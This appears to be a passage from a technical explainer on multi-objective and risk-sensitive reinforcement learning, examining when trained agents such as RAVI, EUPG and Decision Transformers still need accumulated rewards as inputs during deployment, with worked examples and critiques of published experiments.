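2. For one step left, it tries every action in every combination of state and total. It adds the action's reward to the total, rounds the result, looks up the value of each possible next state, and averages these values by their probabilities.
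3. It stores the best action and its value, then repeats the work for two steps left, three steps left and so on, up to *T*.

To use the finished table, the agent looks up its state, its current total and the time left.

The paper gives the running time as proportional to

$$|S|^2\,|A|\left(\frac{T}{\alpha}\right)^d$$

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions and *d* is the number of objectives. The exponent causes the trouble. With 100 steps and α = 1, the last factor is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five. Halving α makes the work four times as large with two objectives and 32 times as large with five. Even so, this is far less than planning separately for every possible history, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The calculations for a given number of remaining steps are independent of one another, so a graphics processor can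 do many at once. In the team's tests, one ran RAVI about 560 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

Peng and colleagues also prove that RAVI comes as close to the best possible policy as the user wants if α is small enough. The proof assumes that the utility is smooth, since otherwise a tiny rounding error could cause a large loss, and that the reward for a given action in a given state is not random. Meeting the guarantee takes a lot of computation. For one fairness utility, a sum of logarithms, their formula gives an α of 0.00025 for two objectives, 100 steps and an acceptable error of 0.1, so each total has 400,000 possible values. Their main experiments used α = 1, which is far too coarse for the guarantee to apply.

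### What the experiments found

The taxi and the two-step example show that accumulated reward can matter. Roijers and colleagues tested how much it matters to an agent that learns by trial and error. They started from a policy-gradient method, which runs an episode and then makes each action more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it. Their version, Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), minimises

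$$L=-\sum_t u\left(\mathbf{R}^-_t+\mathbf{R}^+_t\right)\log\pi\left(a_t\mid s_t,\mathbf{R}^-_t,t\right)$$

Unlike the ordinary method, EUPG scores each action by the utility of the whole episode, including the rewards from before the action, and gives the policy the accumulated reward **R**⁻ as an input. The change in scoring affects only the learning rule, so it doesn't require rewards once training ends. But the trained policy still needs rewards to compute **R**⁻.

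The team could separate the two effects because they trained four variants, with and without each change. On the fish-and-wood problem, they averaged 16 runs of about 20,000 episodes each:

| Learning rule scores actions by | Policy receives state and time | Policy also receives accumulated reward |
|---|---|---|
| utility of future rewards | much worse | learned slightly faster at first, then levelled off |
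| utility of the whole return | much worse | kept improving and ended highest |

On this problem, the input mattered more than the scoring. A policy without that input can still follow a timetable, fishing for a fixed number of steps and then walking to the woods, but it can't leave early after a good catch or stay longer after a bad one.

The results were different on a second, randomly generated problem with 100 states, eight actions and four objectives. The utility was *v*₁ + *v*₂² + *v*₃² + 0.1*v*₄, where each *v* is the total for one objective. Here the scoring was essential, and both variants that used the whole return did clearly better. Adding the accumulated reward as an input hardly changed the final performance, and it slowed learning a little because the network had more parameters to adjust. Roijers and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the problem, in which the agent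 can get from any state to any other and the rewards are highly random. The random variation may average out over a long episode, so that the accumulated reward can be roughly estimated from the time alone.

They nevertheless conclude that every part of EUPG is necessary. The evidence supports a weaker claim about the input, which was essential on one problem they had designed to require it and barely helped on the other.

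Peng and colleagues compared RAVI with four other methods on a larger taxi problem. The taxi moves on a 15-by-15 grid for 100 steps, carries one passenger at a time and serves between two and five groups of passengers. One of the utilities is Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the groups' totals, which is zero if any group gets nothing. Another is the total of the worst-served group. The scores below are averages over ten runs.

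| Method | Uses accumulated reward | Nash, two groups | Nash, five groups | Worst-served, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVI | yes | 7.56 | 2.31 | 3.00 |
| Welfare Q-learning | yes | 5.34 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| Taking turns, planned | no | 6.41 | 0 | 4.07 |
| Taking turns, learned | no | 5.14 | 0 | 3.48 |
| Weighted sum | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two turn-taking methods serve the groups one after another, for equal lengths of time. One plans its routes from a model of the town, as RAVI does, and the other learns them by trial and error.

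RAVI has the best Nash scores, and its advantage is larger with five groups, where only the two methods that use accumulated reward scored above zero. With two groups and the worst-served utility, however, both versions of taking turns beat RAVI. No policy could beat an exact solution to the same problem, so RAVI's rounding or some other approximation probably lowered its score in that case.

These results don't isolate the effect of using accumulated reward as an input. Welfare Q-learning also uses it, yet with two groups it scored lower on both utilities than the planned version of taking turns. RAVI had a complete model of the town, while Welfare Q-learning had to learn from experience. Peng and colleagues say taking turns did badly with five groups because of its fixed timetable, and a better timetable might have done well. The test environments also contain no randomness, so from a given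 start, a fixed list of actions could match the best policy without tracking any rewards. To measure the effect of the input, the researchers would have needed a version of RAVI without it and a town where trips sometimes go wrong.

A smaller taxi experiment in *AETDICE* shows a learned policy responding to the rewards it has accumulated. In one episode, after the taxi has served the first group three times, the policy trained for ESR switches to the second group. Over 100 episodes, it consistently serves both groups.

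More recent work tends to include accumulated reward as an input without testing whether it helps. In *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) returned to the fish-and-wood problem with a higher chance of success at the river, a lower chance in the woods, and 13 steps. Their new method reached a utility of about 1.4, compared with about 1.3 for the older method MOCAC, and it also beat EUPG. All three methods give the policy its accumulated reward, so the comparison shows which learns best with that input but not how they would do without it.

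### Keeping the totals up to date

RAVI's table lists an action for each combination of state, total and time, and EUPG's network includes the totals among its inputs. Both policies must be given the current totals to choose actions properly, in deployment as well as in training.

Vamplew and Foale pointed out in their 2026 note that such an agent needs rewards, or some substitute for them, even when its policy is frozen. They think earlier researchers missed this because most studied performance during learning, when rewards are available anyway. It is also easy to miss in Geibel's battery example, because the robot reads its accumulated cost from an ordinary sensor, the battery gauge, which nobody would think of as a reward signal.

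Programmers had already encountered this requirement in practice. *Evaluations*, a documentation page for the multi-objective algorithm library MORL-Baselines, describes a general routine, `eval_mo`, for running a trained agent through an episode, and a separate one, `eval_mo_reward_conditioned`, for agents whose policy takes accumulated reward as an input. The library's function for getting a trained EUPG agent's best action likewise takes both the current observation and the accumulated reward. This causes no difficulty in a simulator, which returns a reward vector after every action.

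In their simulation of toxic exposure, Mertens and colleagues calculated each employee's daily dose from the task's toxicity, the employee's skill and some random variation. The scheduler they trained for ESR rotated the employees and kept everyone's monthly total near the limit of 400. A real company using such a scheduler would have to measure what each employee had absorbed every day, because the formula can't predict the random variation.

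Vamplew and Foale use two small examples and no experiments in their note, which is enough to support the basic claim. If a policy takes accumulated reward as an input, someone has to provide it, and the example with left and right proves that leaving it out can halve the utility. They don't estimate how much a typical agent would lose. The 2018 results suggest that the loss can range from severe to negligible, but those experiments compared agents trained with the input to agents trained without it. An agent that learns to rely on accumulated reward and then loses that input may do worse than one that never had it.

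A test problem from Peng, Pauwels and Baier makes it possible to follow such a failure step by step. An agent climbs a ladder with two rails and 60 rungs. Moving forward on the top rail pays (1, 0), and on the bottom rail (0, 1). Crossing between rails costs 0.5 on both objectives, and each intended move fails a quarter of the time. The utility is the smaller of 2*R*₁ and *R*₂, where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two totals. One policy they studied depends on a single quantity, the imbalance

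$$z=R_2-2R_1$$

The agent crosses from the top rail if *z* falls below about −13 and from the bottom rail if *z* rises above about 13. Otherwise, it keeps going. With this rule, it reaches a utility of about 20.

Suppose that the reward signal fails when *z* is −15 and the software records zeros from then on. The agent correctly crosses to the bottom rail. After 15 forward steps there, the true imbalance is gone, and about 13 steps later the agent should cross back. But its recorded *z* is still −15, so it stays on the bottom rail and tries to return whenever a failed move puts it on the top rail. Its parameters have not changed, and it still observes which rung it is on.

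## Do all multi-objective agents need rewards after training, and do only they?

No, on both counts. Some multi-objective agents can run without rewards after training, and some agents with a single objective can't. A trained policy needs its past rewards only when two conditions hold together:

- the accumulated reward can differ between moments at which all the policy's other inputs are the same;
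- the difference changes which action is best.

The agent on the ladder meets both conditions. It can stand on the same rung with different imbalances between its two totals, and the imbalance determines whether it should change rails.

### Utilities that ignore the past

With a linear utility, the second condition fails, because past rewards add the same amount to every action's total, just as they do for an agent with one reward. Suppose the owner of the two farms valued water at 2 per unit on one farm and 1 per unit on the other. Sending 3 units to the first farm would be worth 6 and sending 4 to the second 4, however much each farm had already received, so the controller could run without flow meters. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, proves more generally that with a linear utility and finitely many states and actions,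 there is always a best policy that takes only the state as input and never randomises, under both SER and ESR.

Under SER, the same is true of any increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its square root. The policy with the highest average income also has the highest square root of average income, so taking the square root doesn't change which policy is best. Under ESR it can change the best policy, because the square root applies to each episode separately.

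One kind of non-linear utility doesn't create the need even under ESR. Let *u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−λ*x*), where *x* is a single return or a weighted sum of several and λ is positive. If *C* is the part of *x* already received and *F* is the part still to come, then

$$-e^{-\lambda(C+F)}=e^{-\lambda C}\left(-e^{-\lambda F}\right)$$

With an exponential utility function, past rewards multiply every action's utility by the same positive number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A user with this utility function dislikes risk equally whether they are rich or poor. With discounting, the agent still doesn't need its past rewards, but it does need to know how much time has passed, because a gamble of a given size counts for less later in the episode.

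Applying the utility at each step, which Mertens and colleagues call returns of scalarised rewards, doesn't create a need for rewards after training either, because past steps again contribute a fixed amount to the total. The objectives can interact in any way within a step but not across steps, so a farm's surplus in the morning can't make up for its shortage in the afternoon.

### When the total never varies

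The first condition fails if the policy's other inputs already determine the accumulated reward. Vamplew and Foale give two examples. One is a task that gives no reward until its final step, such as a delivery scored for speed and care only on arrival, so the accumulated reward is always zero until then. The other is a fully deterministic environment, where they say the accumulated reward is the same whenever the agent reaches a given state.

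That description of deterministic environments needs a small correction. The robot taxi in the previous section works in a deterministic town, yet it should take a ride the first time it is in neighbourhood A and drive away the next time, when its total reward is higher. The taxi still doesn't need to read its rewards, because it can tell the two visits apart with a clock. If episodes can begin in different places, the agent may also have to remember where it started.

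Some learning algorithms use the accumulated reward even so. Multi-objective Q-learning stores a vector **Q**(*s*, *a*) that estimates the future rewards for each action, and it picks the action with the highest

$$u\left(\mathbf{r}^{acc}+\mathbf{Q}(s,a)\right)$$

Suppose that the first reward in Vamplew and Foale's two-step example were always (4, 0). Based on future rewards alone, left and right would both have a utility of 0, but including the accumulated reward raises the utility of right to 4. The algorithm therefore needs the accumulated reward to identify the best action, even though that action is the same every time.

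This need comes from how the algorithm chooses actions, and developers can remove it. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, they can run the trained agent once, record its action at every step, and deploy the list of actions instead.

### The dispute over SER

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that optimises for SER needs its past rewards. Vamplew and Foale concentrate on ESR, but say in a footnote that an agent can also need the augmented state under SER, citing a 2022 paper they wrote with Richard Dazeley. Mertens and colleagues say that the state has to include the accumulated reward under both criteria. By contrast, Rodriguez-Soto's results show that if an optimal policy exists under SER, then one exists that takes only the state as input, although it may have to choose its actions at random.

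The argument starts from the fact that SER judges a policy only by its average return. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write this average in terms of the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

If **R**(*s*, *a*) is the average reward vector for an action, the expected return is

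$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\mathbf{R}(s,a)$$

Now take any policy, including one that reads its past rewards, and calculate its occupancy measure. Then build a second policy that ignores the past and picks each action with probability

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}$$

The second policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as the first, so it has the same average return and the same SER utility. For this to hold in a task with a deadline, the state must include the time left.

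The two policies match for a given starting state or mix of starting states. Rodriguez-Soto words the result more strongly, as if a single policy could match the original from every starting state at once. That can't be right in general, because a policy with memory can act differently in the same state depending on where the episode began. But the weaker version is enough for SER.

In Vamplew and Foale's two-step example, an agent that knows its first reward can always finish with (4, 4). Without that knowledge, it can choose left or right by coin toss, which gives an average return of (2, 2) + (2, 2) = (4, 4). Its SER utility is therefore also 4, and seeing the reward would not increase it. Under ESR, the coin toss still has a utility of only 2.

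If the designers forbid coin tosses, the agent again needs rewards after training. An agent that always goes left has an average return of (6, 2) and an SER utility of 2, while one that picks its action according to the first reward still gets 4. But the first reward is useful under SER only because it is random, so any other fair coin would work as well.

Under SER, the need for rewards after training comes from insisting on a deterministic policy. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) considers only deterministic policies, since some applications may accept nothing else. That restriction is reasonable, but it rules out almost all of the best trade-offs between objectives, which Lu and colleagues point out require a randomised policy.

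Ding and colleagues also clarify that, when rewards are random, the 2022 paper recommends that an agent optimising for SER add up the expected reward of each step it has taken, not the reward it received. The agent can get these expected values from a model learned in training, so even this augmented state doesn't require live rewards.

None of this removes the need for continuing rewards under ESR. Rodriguez-Soto suggests that a policy that takes only the state as input can be optimal under ESR for any continuous utility, assuming without proof that such policies can produce every return that any policy can. In the two-step example, the utility is continuous and such policies can produce all three possible returns, (8, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 8). Yet the best such policy averages a utility of 2, against 4 for a policy that reads its rewards. The suggested result can therefore hold only if the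 comparison leaves out policies that read their rewards.

### Space Traders and greedy choices

Some learning algorithms also fail under SER for a different reason, and giving them the accumulated reward doesn't fix it. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) introduces a small task called Space Traders to show this. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take one of three routes, and if a leg fails, the episode ends. The reward has two parts: 1 for completing the round trip, and a negative number for the time each leg takes.

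| Route | Chance of success | Average time, A to B | Average time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The user wants the shortest average time that still gives at least an 88% chance of completing the trip. Both figures are averages over many trips, so the criterion is SER. These are some of the possible plans:

| Way out | Way back | Chance of completing the trip | Average time |
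|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

Of the nine deterministic plans, the best is to go direct and return by the indirect route. This policy needs to know only which planet the ship is on. Multi-objective Q-learning nevertheless tends to miss it, because it chooses greedily at each planet:

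1. At B, teleporting fails the 88% test. The direct and indirect routes both pass, and the direct one is faster, so the agent settles on direct.
2. At A, the agent assumes that it will return by the direct route. Going out directly would then give a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of success and teleporting would give 76.5%, so both fail the test.
3. The agent therefore goes out by the indirect route. Its plan has the same chance of success as the best one but takes 5.4 units longer.

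The accumulated reward doesn't help the agent at B, because it has earned 0 for success whichever way it got there. To choose well, it would have to consider the trips on which it never reached B. Vamplew and colleagues explain that the right choice on one branch of a random process depends on what happens on the other branches and how likely they are. An agent that knows only its own episode's rewards lacks that information.

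Ding and colleagues tested this in 20 runs of 20,000 episodes each. The standard algorithm, which adds up expected rewards, ended with the best plan in one run. When they gradually lowered the learning rate to reduce noise in the estimates, the algorithm chose the indirect route out and the direct route back in all 20 runs.

They then tried penalising failure with a reward of −1, which lowered the required average from 0.88 to 0.76. An agent that has gone out directly now reaches B with an expected total of −0.1. Returning directly would bring the average to −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, which is too low, while returning indirectly would bring it to 0.9. The algorithm now found the best plan in all 20 runs. The total helped because it recorded which route the agent had taken, which the agent could have remembered instead. But when the researchers added a stop on the direct route, so that the penalty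 for failure came later, the algorithm went back to the worse plan.

Having the agent commit to one of the nine complete plans at the start of each episode was more dependable. With a falling learning rate, this method found the best plan in all but one trial across every version of the task. The method works only for tiny problems, because the number of plans is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Ten states with three actions each would give 59,049 plans.

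A randomised policy can do better than any of the nine plans. Vamplew and colleagues propose teleporting out on 65% of trips, taking the indirect route out on 35%, and always returning by the indirect route. This policy succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average, so it is both more reliable and faster than the best deterministic plan. If the ship teleports out on 80% of trips instead, its chance of success is exactly 88% and the average time falls to 11.2. The ship uses a random number at A to choose its route, so it doesn't need a record of its rewards.

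Switching to ESR would avoid the difficulty with greedy choices, but it would also change the goal. The ship would have to succeed on every trip, so it would always take the indirect route both ways, at 22 units. Vamplew and colleagues reject ESR for a trader who makes many trips and cares about the average.

### One objective is enough

An agent with a single reward may need to know its running total if the user's utility is non-linear. Suppose the utility is 1 if the total reaches 10 and 0 otherwise, and the agent's last action is a choice between a sure reward of 3 and an even chance of 10 or nothing.

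| Accumulated reward | Sure 3 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | total 10, utility 1 | total 17 or 7, expected utility 0.5 |
| 0 | total 3, utility 0 | total 10 or 0, expected utility 0.5 |

The agent should take the sure 3 if it has already collected 7, and gamble if it has collected nothing. If these two cases are equally likely, a policy that uses the total to make this choice has an expected utility of 0.75, while any policy without access to the total gets 0.5.

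An agent can need rewards after training even without a sharp target. Economists often represent a dislike of risk with a utility that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. If the agent has accumulated nothing, the sure 3 has a utility of √3 ≈ 1.73 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½√10 ≈ 1.58, so it should take the sure 3. If it has already accumulated 7, the sure 3 gives √10 ≈ 3.16 and the gamble gives ½(√17 + √7) ≈ 3.38, so it should gamble. The accumulated reward again reverses the choice, but in the opposite direction.

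Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) treat the two kinds of agent as one problem in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They mention that many investment bankers before the 2008 financial crash had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on their returns. A banker who had already lost money could earn a bonus only by taking larger and larger risks. An agent with this pay scheme would need to know its losses so far to choose its best next move. The paper's planning methods simulate possible futures, add the rewards already received to each one, and only then apply the utility function.

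Some recent algorithms learn the whole distribution of future returns instead of only the average. This helps an agent calculate expected utilities, but the agent still needs to know its total so far. In the example with the target of 10, even an agent that knows the exact odds of the gamble can't tell whether to take it without that total.

The same is true of conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, for example the worst 5%. For a return *G*, it equals

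$$\max_b\left\{b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ b-G)\right]\right\}$$

Once *b* is fixed, this is an expected utility with a kink at *b*. Falling short of *b* reduces it, while exceeding *b* adds nothing. To maximise it, an agent has to know how far its running total is from *b*.

### Spending a safety budget

Many safety rules limit a cost that builds up over time, such as noise, wear or radiation. If the limit applies to every episode, the agent can start with a budget and subtract each cost as it occurs:

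$$b_{t+1}=b_t-c_t$$

The policy then takes the remaining budget *b* as an input. Since *b* is the limit minus the accumulated cost, this is another augmented state, much like Geibel's from 2006.

Suppose a delivery drone may spend at most 10 minutes of each trip above houses. Near the end of a trip, it can take a shortcut that adds 4 minutes above houses. If it has used 3 minutes so far, it can take the shortcut and finish with 7, but if it has used 8, it would finish with 12 and break the limit. A drone that didn't track this time would have to give up the shortcut on every trip to be sure of obeying the limit.

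If the limit applies only to the average over many trips, the drone doesn't have to track how much time it has used. Suppose it reaches the shortcut with 3 minutes used on half its trips and 8 on the others. Taking the shortcut every time gives an average of 9.5 minutes, which is within the limit. The argument from the occupancy measure applies here too, because the average cost and average reward both depend only on how often the drone takes each action in each state. If a regulator wants the limit to hold on every flight, the drone also needs a working record of its costs.

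The policy needs the running count whether one describes the cost as a second objective or as a constraint on a single objective.

### Changing the criterion changes the behaviour

Designers who can't supply rewards in deployment might choose a criterion that doesn't require them. Mertens and colleagues' experiment with toxic substances shows what can go wrong. In each simulated month of 30 days, a scheduler assigns three employees to three tasks every day. An employee's average daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the employee's skill:

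| Employee | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The monthly utility adds up the three employees' values on the smooth curve from the previous section. A daily utility, also a sum over the employees, falls steeply at a dose of around 25. The team trained a scheduler for each criterion with a different learning algorithm, using three random seeds each, and compared the totals over 50 simulated months:

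- **Daily utility:** the scheduler mostly left each employee on the task that suited their skill.
- **Monthly utility, ESR:** its rotation, which kept all three totals near 400, meant exceeding the daily limit at times.
- **Monthly utility, SER:** it rotated employees 1 and 2 and gave the most toxic work to employee 3, the least experienced.
- **All three combined:** it optimised the product of the daily, monthly and long-run utilities, and put employee 3 on the most toxic task even more often.

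The daily scheduler doesn't need anyone's accumulated dose as an input, so it might appeal to a company that can't measure exposure. But if employee 1 did task 1 every day, they would absorb about 17.5 × 30 = 525 units a month, well above 400. The scheduler would still be working correctly, because the daily utility doesn't limit the monthly total.

Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and attribute the different schedules to the different criteria. Their formulas support only part of that explanation. The table below uses average doses to score three schedules by the monthly utility, out of a maximum of 3.

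| Schedule | Monthly totals for employees 1, 2 and 3 | Monthly utility |
|---|---|---|
| Employee 3 always on task 1, employee 1 on task 2, employee 2 on task 3 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 |
| Everyone on the task that suits their skill | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 |
| Everyone near the limit | 400, 400, 400 | 1.50 |

Random variation in the doses shifts these scores a little but doesn't change their order. The ESR scheduler learned a schedule that keeps everyone near 400, which is therefore far from the best under ESR. Sacrificing employee 3 scores higher under both ESR and SER. The difference between the two trained schedulers probably comes more from the learning algorithms than from the criteria.

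The contrast with the daily criterion is sounder. Under the daily utility, matching tasks to skills scores about 2.98 out of 3 per day, while sacrificing employee 3 scores about 2.00. Under the monthly utility, sacrificing employee 3 scores slightly higher. Switching from the monthly criterion to the daily one would free the company from tracking doses, but it would also change which schedule counts as best.

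The change would spare employee 3 here, but the company could fix the problem more directly by choosing a different monthly utility. The current utility is a sum, so two employees with low doses can outweigh a third who absorbs more than four times the limit. A utility based on the worst-off employee would prevent that, though the scheduler would then have to track everyone's dose.

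## Which other agents take rewards as an input while they run?

The MORL-Baselines library uses "reward-conditioned" for a policy that takes its accumulated reward as an input. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), the input is instead a target return, and in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026), it is a description of the reward function. In each case, the network receives a few extra numbers along with the state, but only some of those numbers depend on the rewards that arrive while the agent is running.

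| Extra input | Example | Needs rewards while running? |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated reward | "4 units so far" | yes |
| Return still wanted | "6 more units" | yes |
| Past rewards held in memory | "the left arm paid, the right arm didn't" | yes |
| Weights on the objectives | "70% speed, 30% energy" | no |
| Description of the reward function | "walk, don't run" | no |
| Desired score for a whole answer | "9 out of 10" | no |

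A user can set a target or preference once, but any quantity that depends on the rewards received must be updated as they arrive. The remaining desired return is easy to misclassify because the user chooses its starting value and the rewards then change it.

### Asking for a return

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recorded episodes. They labelled each step with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The network learned to predict the recorded action from the recent states, actions and returns-to-go, so in effect it learned what agents did when a given return followed.

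Nobody knows the future rewards when the trained network is running, so the user enters a desired return instead. After each action, the software subtracts the reward that the agent has just received:

$$\hat R_{t+1}=\hat R_t-r_t \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat R_t=\hat R_0-\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}r_i$$

The network's input is therefore the original target minus the accumulated reward. This is another augmented state, like the drone's remaining budget in the previous section. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) likewise describes the usual target as starting at a constant and falling by the observed rewards, which requires a state that includes the reward history.

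Suppose a user asks for a return of 10 in a three-step episode. The first action earns 4 and the second earns 1.

| Step | Target if rewards are reported | Target if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 10 |

At the last step, the agent has already earned 5 and can take either a sure reward of 5 or a gamble that yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. With a target of 5, the network picks the sure reward, and the total return is exactly 10. With a target of 10, it picks the gamble, because the only recorded agents that earned 10 from this position gambled and won. The gamble yields 1 on average, so the average total return falls from 10 to 6.

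An outdated target isn't always harmful. If a safe action had given a reward of 10 at the last step, the outdated target would have raised the return to 15. Chen and colleagues found that setting a target above the return of any recorded episode sometimes worked, as in the Atari game Seaquest. In a game, a target that stays too high may lead the agent to play as well as it can. Such a target is more dangerous if high returns in the training data came from luck, or if the user wants the agent to hit the target without exceeding it.

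When an agent has several objectives, an outdated target also distorts the balance between them. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) trained a network whose inputs are the state, a desired return for each objective and the number of steps in which to reach those returns. If the owner of the two farms asks for 6 units of water for each farm and the first receives 4 in the morning, the target should change from (6, 6) to (2, 6). If the flow meters fail, the target stays at (6, 6), and the controller keeps treating the farms alike even though the second has received nothing.

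The network learns by imitating its own best episodes. Training starts with random episodes, and the algorithm labels each step with the return that followed and the number of steps left. It then picks one of the best trade-offs found so far, sets a target slightly higher on one objective, and adds the resulting episode to the training data. A single network learns many trade-offs, and the user chooses one by entering a target.

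The team's test problems differ in how much they depend on a live signal. In one, a submarine trades the fuel it uses against the value of the treasure it finds. It could work out its fuel use by counting its own moves, without an outside signal. In another, the agent controls the traffic lights at a crossroads, where the rewards depend on how many cars get through and how long they wait. It can't work those out from its own actions, so it needs sensors.

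*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applies the same method to epidemics and specifies that the subtraction happens at every step of execution. A government using such a policy would have to measure the outcomes of its interventions as the epidemic went on.

### When the target stops falling

Chen and colleagues came close to testing a fixed target. They withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode, so the target couldn't fall along the way. They then compared scores for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on a scale where 100 represents an expert:

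| Training data | Rewards at every step | One reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Half medium, half expert | 107.6 | 107.3 |
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 |
| Recordings from an agent still learning | 82.7 | 78.5 |

The losses are small, and with only three training runs per score, the last loss is within the reported variation between runs. But the researchers also delayed the rewards in the training data, so the network had learned from targets that stayed constant, like those it received in the test. The result shows that designers can build a Decision Transformer to work with a constant target, but not that one trained on falling targets would still perform well if they stopped falling.

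The network may not need the target's full history. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that the difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward between them. In the standard model of a partly hidden environment, past rewards add nothing to what the observations reveal about the current situation, so the earlier returns-to-go are redundant. Their version, which uses only the latest return-to-go, clearly outperformed the original. Simply hiding the earlier values from the original network brought a minor improvement.

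This simplification still requires rewards, because calculating the latest return-to-go means subtracting every past reward. The argument also fails if rewards give clues about the hidden situation, as with the two arms that sometimes swap.

*Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (Wang, 2026) tested a network that predicted the genre of the next film or anime series in a user's history from a window of 20 interactions. Its return input, the return-to-go, was the sum of the user's next 20 ratings. Removing this input barely changed the network's accuracy. For films, its top guess was right 22.14% of the time with the input and 22.00% without it. For anime, the figures were 38.22% and 38.24%.

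Wang also changed the requested return from a low value to a high one. Replacing only the current value raised the share of crime films among the predictions by 1.8 percentage points on average, while replacing all 20 values in the window raised it by 23.6 points. For anime, neither change noticeably affected the share of the genre Wang tracked. The film result matters for a broken reward signal because a target that never falls eventually fills the whole window with the same number. A network can respond strongly to such a window even if it hardly reacts to one wrong value.

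These tests measured predictions about recorded behaviour. Nobody acted on the predictions, so the results can't show how much reward an agent would lose. The version without the input had also never learned to rely on it.

Two other teams cut off the reward signal while the agent was acting, but they also cut off its observations of the environment. In *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) simulated robots controlled over an unreliable connection. Each lost message contained both the state and the reward information, and the agent kept using the last values it had received. When trained on expert data for a two-legged walker, the Decision Transformer scored close to zero once more than 67% of messages were lost. The team trained another version on recordings with deliberate gaps and gave it the number of steps since the last message. That version's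 score barely fell even with 80% of messages lost.

The lost rewards may have contributed little to the collapse. A conventional agent trained with TD3, whose policy takes no rewards as input, also fell close to zero. Isolating the effect of the rewards would have required dropping them while keeping the states.

In *OnDeFog*, Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues (2026) took a Decision Transformer that improves through its own attempts and added training with missing messages. As more messages went missing, performance declined sharply without this training and more gradually with it. When few messages were lost, the version with the added training performed about as well as the other or slightly worse, probably because they had trained it for much worse conditions.

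In Hu and colleagues' set-up, the robot's end of the connection adds up the rewards and sends the total, so a lost message causes a temporary error instead of a permanent one. In the example with a target of 10, suppose that the message after the first reward, 4, is lost and the message after the second reward, 1, arrives. If the robot sent single rewards, the agent would receive only the 1 and set its remaining target to 9. Because the robot sends totals, the agent receives 5 and correctly sets its remaining target to 5.

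### Doing without the subtraction

Rewards sometimes arrive too late to be used. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether LinkedIn should send a user a notification. A user may click on one notification after the system has already decided about the next, so the system can't subtract the click in time.

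The researchers therefore trained the network to predict the return-to-go from the user's recent history and current state. Operators choose a quantile for each objective. For example, a quantile of 0.9 sets a target return with a predicted one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. In a live test, the system produced 0.72% more user sessions than LinkedIn's earlier reinforcement-learning agent. The two agents differed in many ways, so the gain can't be credited to the predicted target alone. The new system still takes rewards as inputs because the history includes them.

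*Reinformer* (2024) also has the model predict its own return-to-go, which is meant to be the highest return that seems achievable. In a simulated kitchen, the prediction stayed high after the robot had finished only the first part of its task, so the model kept working on the rest. If such a prediction uses only states and actions, the policy can run without rewards.

A predicted target suits a user who wants as much reward as possible, because past rewards then cancel out. In such a task, the ordinary Decision Transformer needs rewards only because of how it chooses its actions. But the owner who wants 6 units for each farm can't rely on a predicted target, because a forecast of how much water each farm could still receive doesn't include how much each has already had.

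Whether a request needs updating can also depend on how the user words it. In *RvS* (2021), one version of the policy takes a target for average future reward per step. Suppose a user wants a total of 10 over five steps, which is an average of 2. If the first step earns 4, the remaining four need to average only 1.5, so the user has to lower the target. A user who instead wants an average of 2 from now on, regardless of past rewards, can keep the target at 2.

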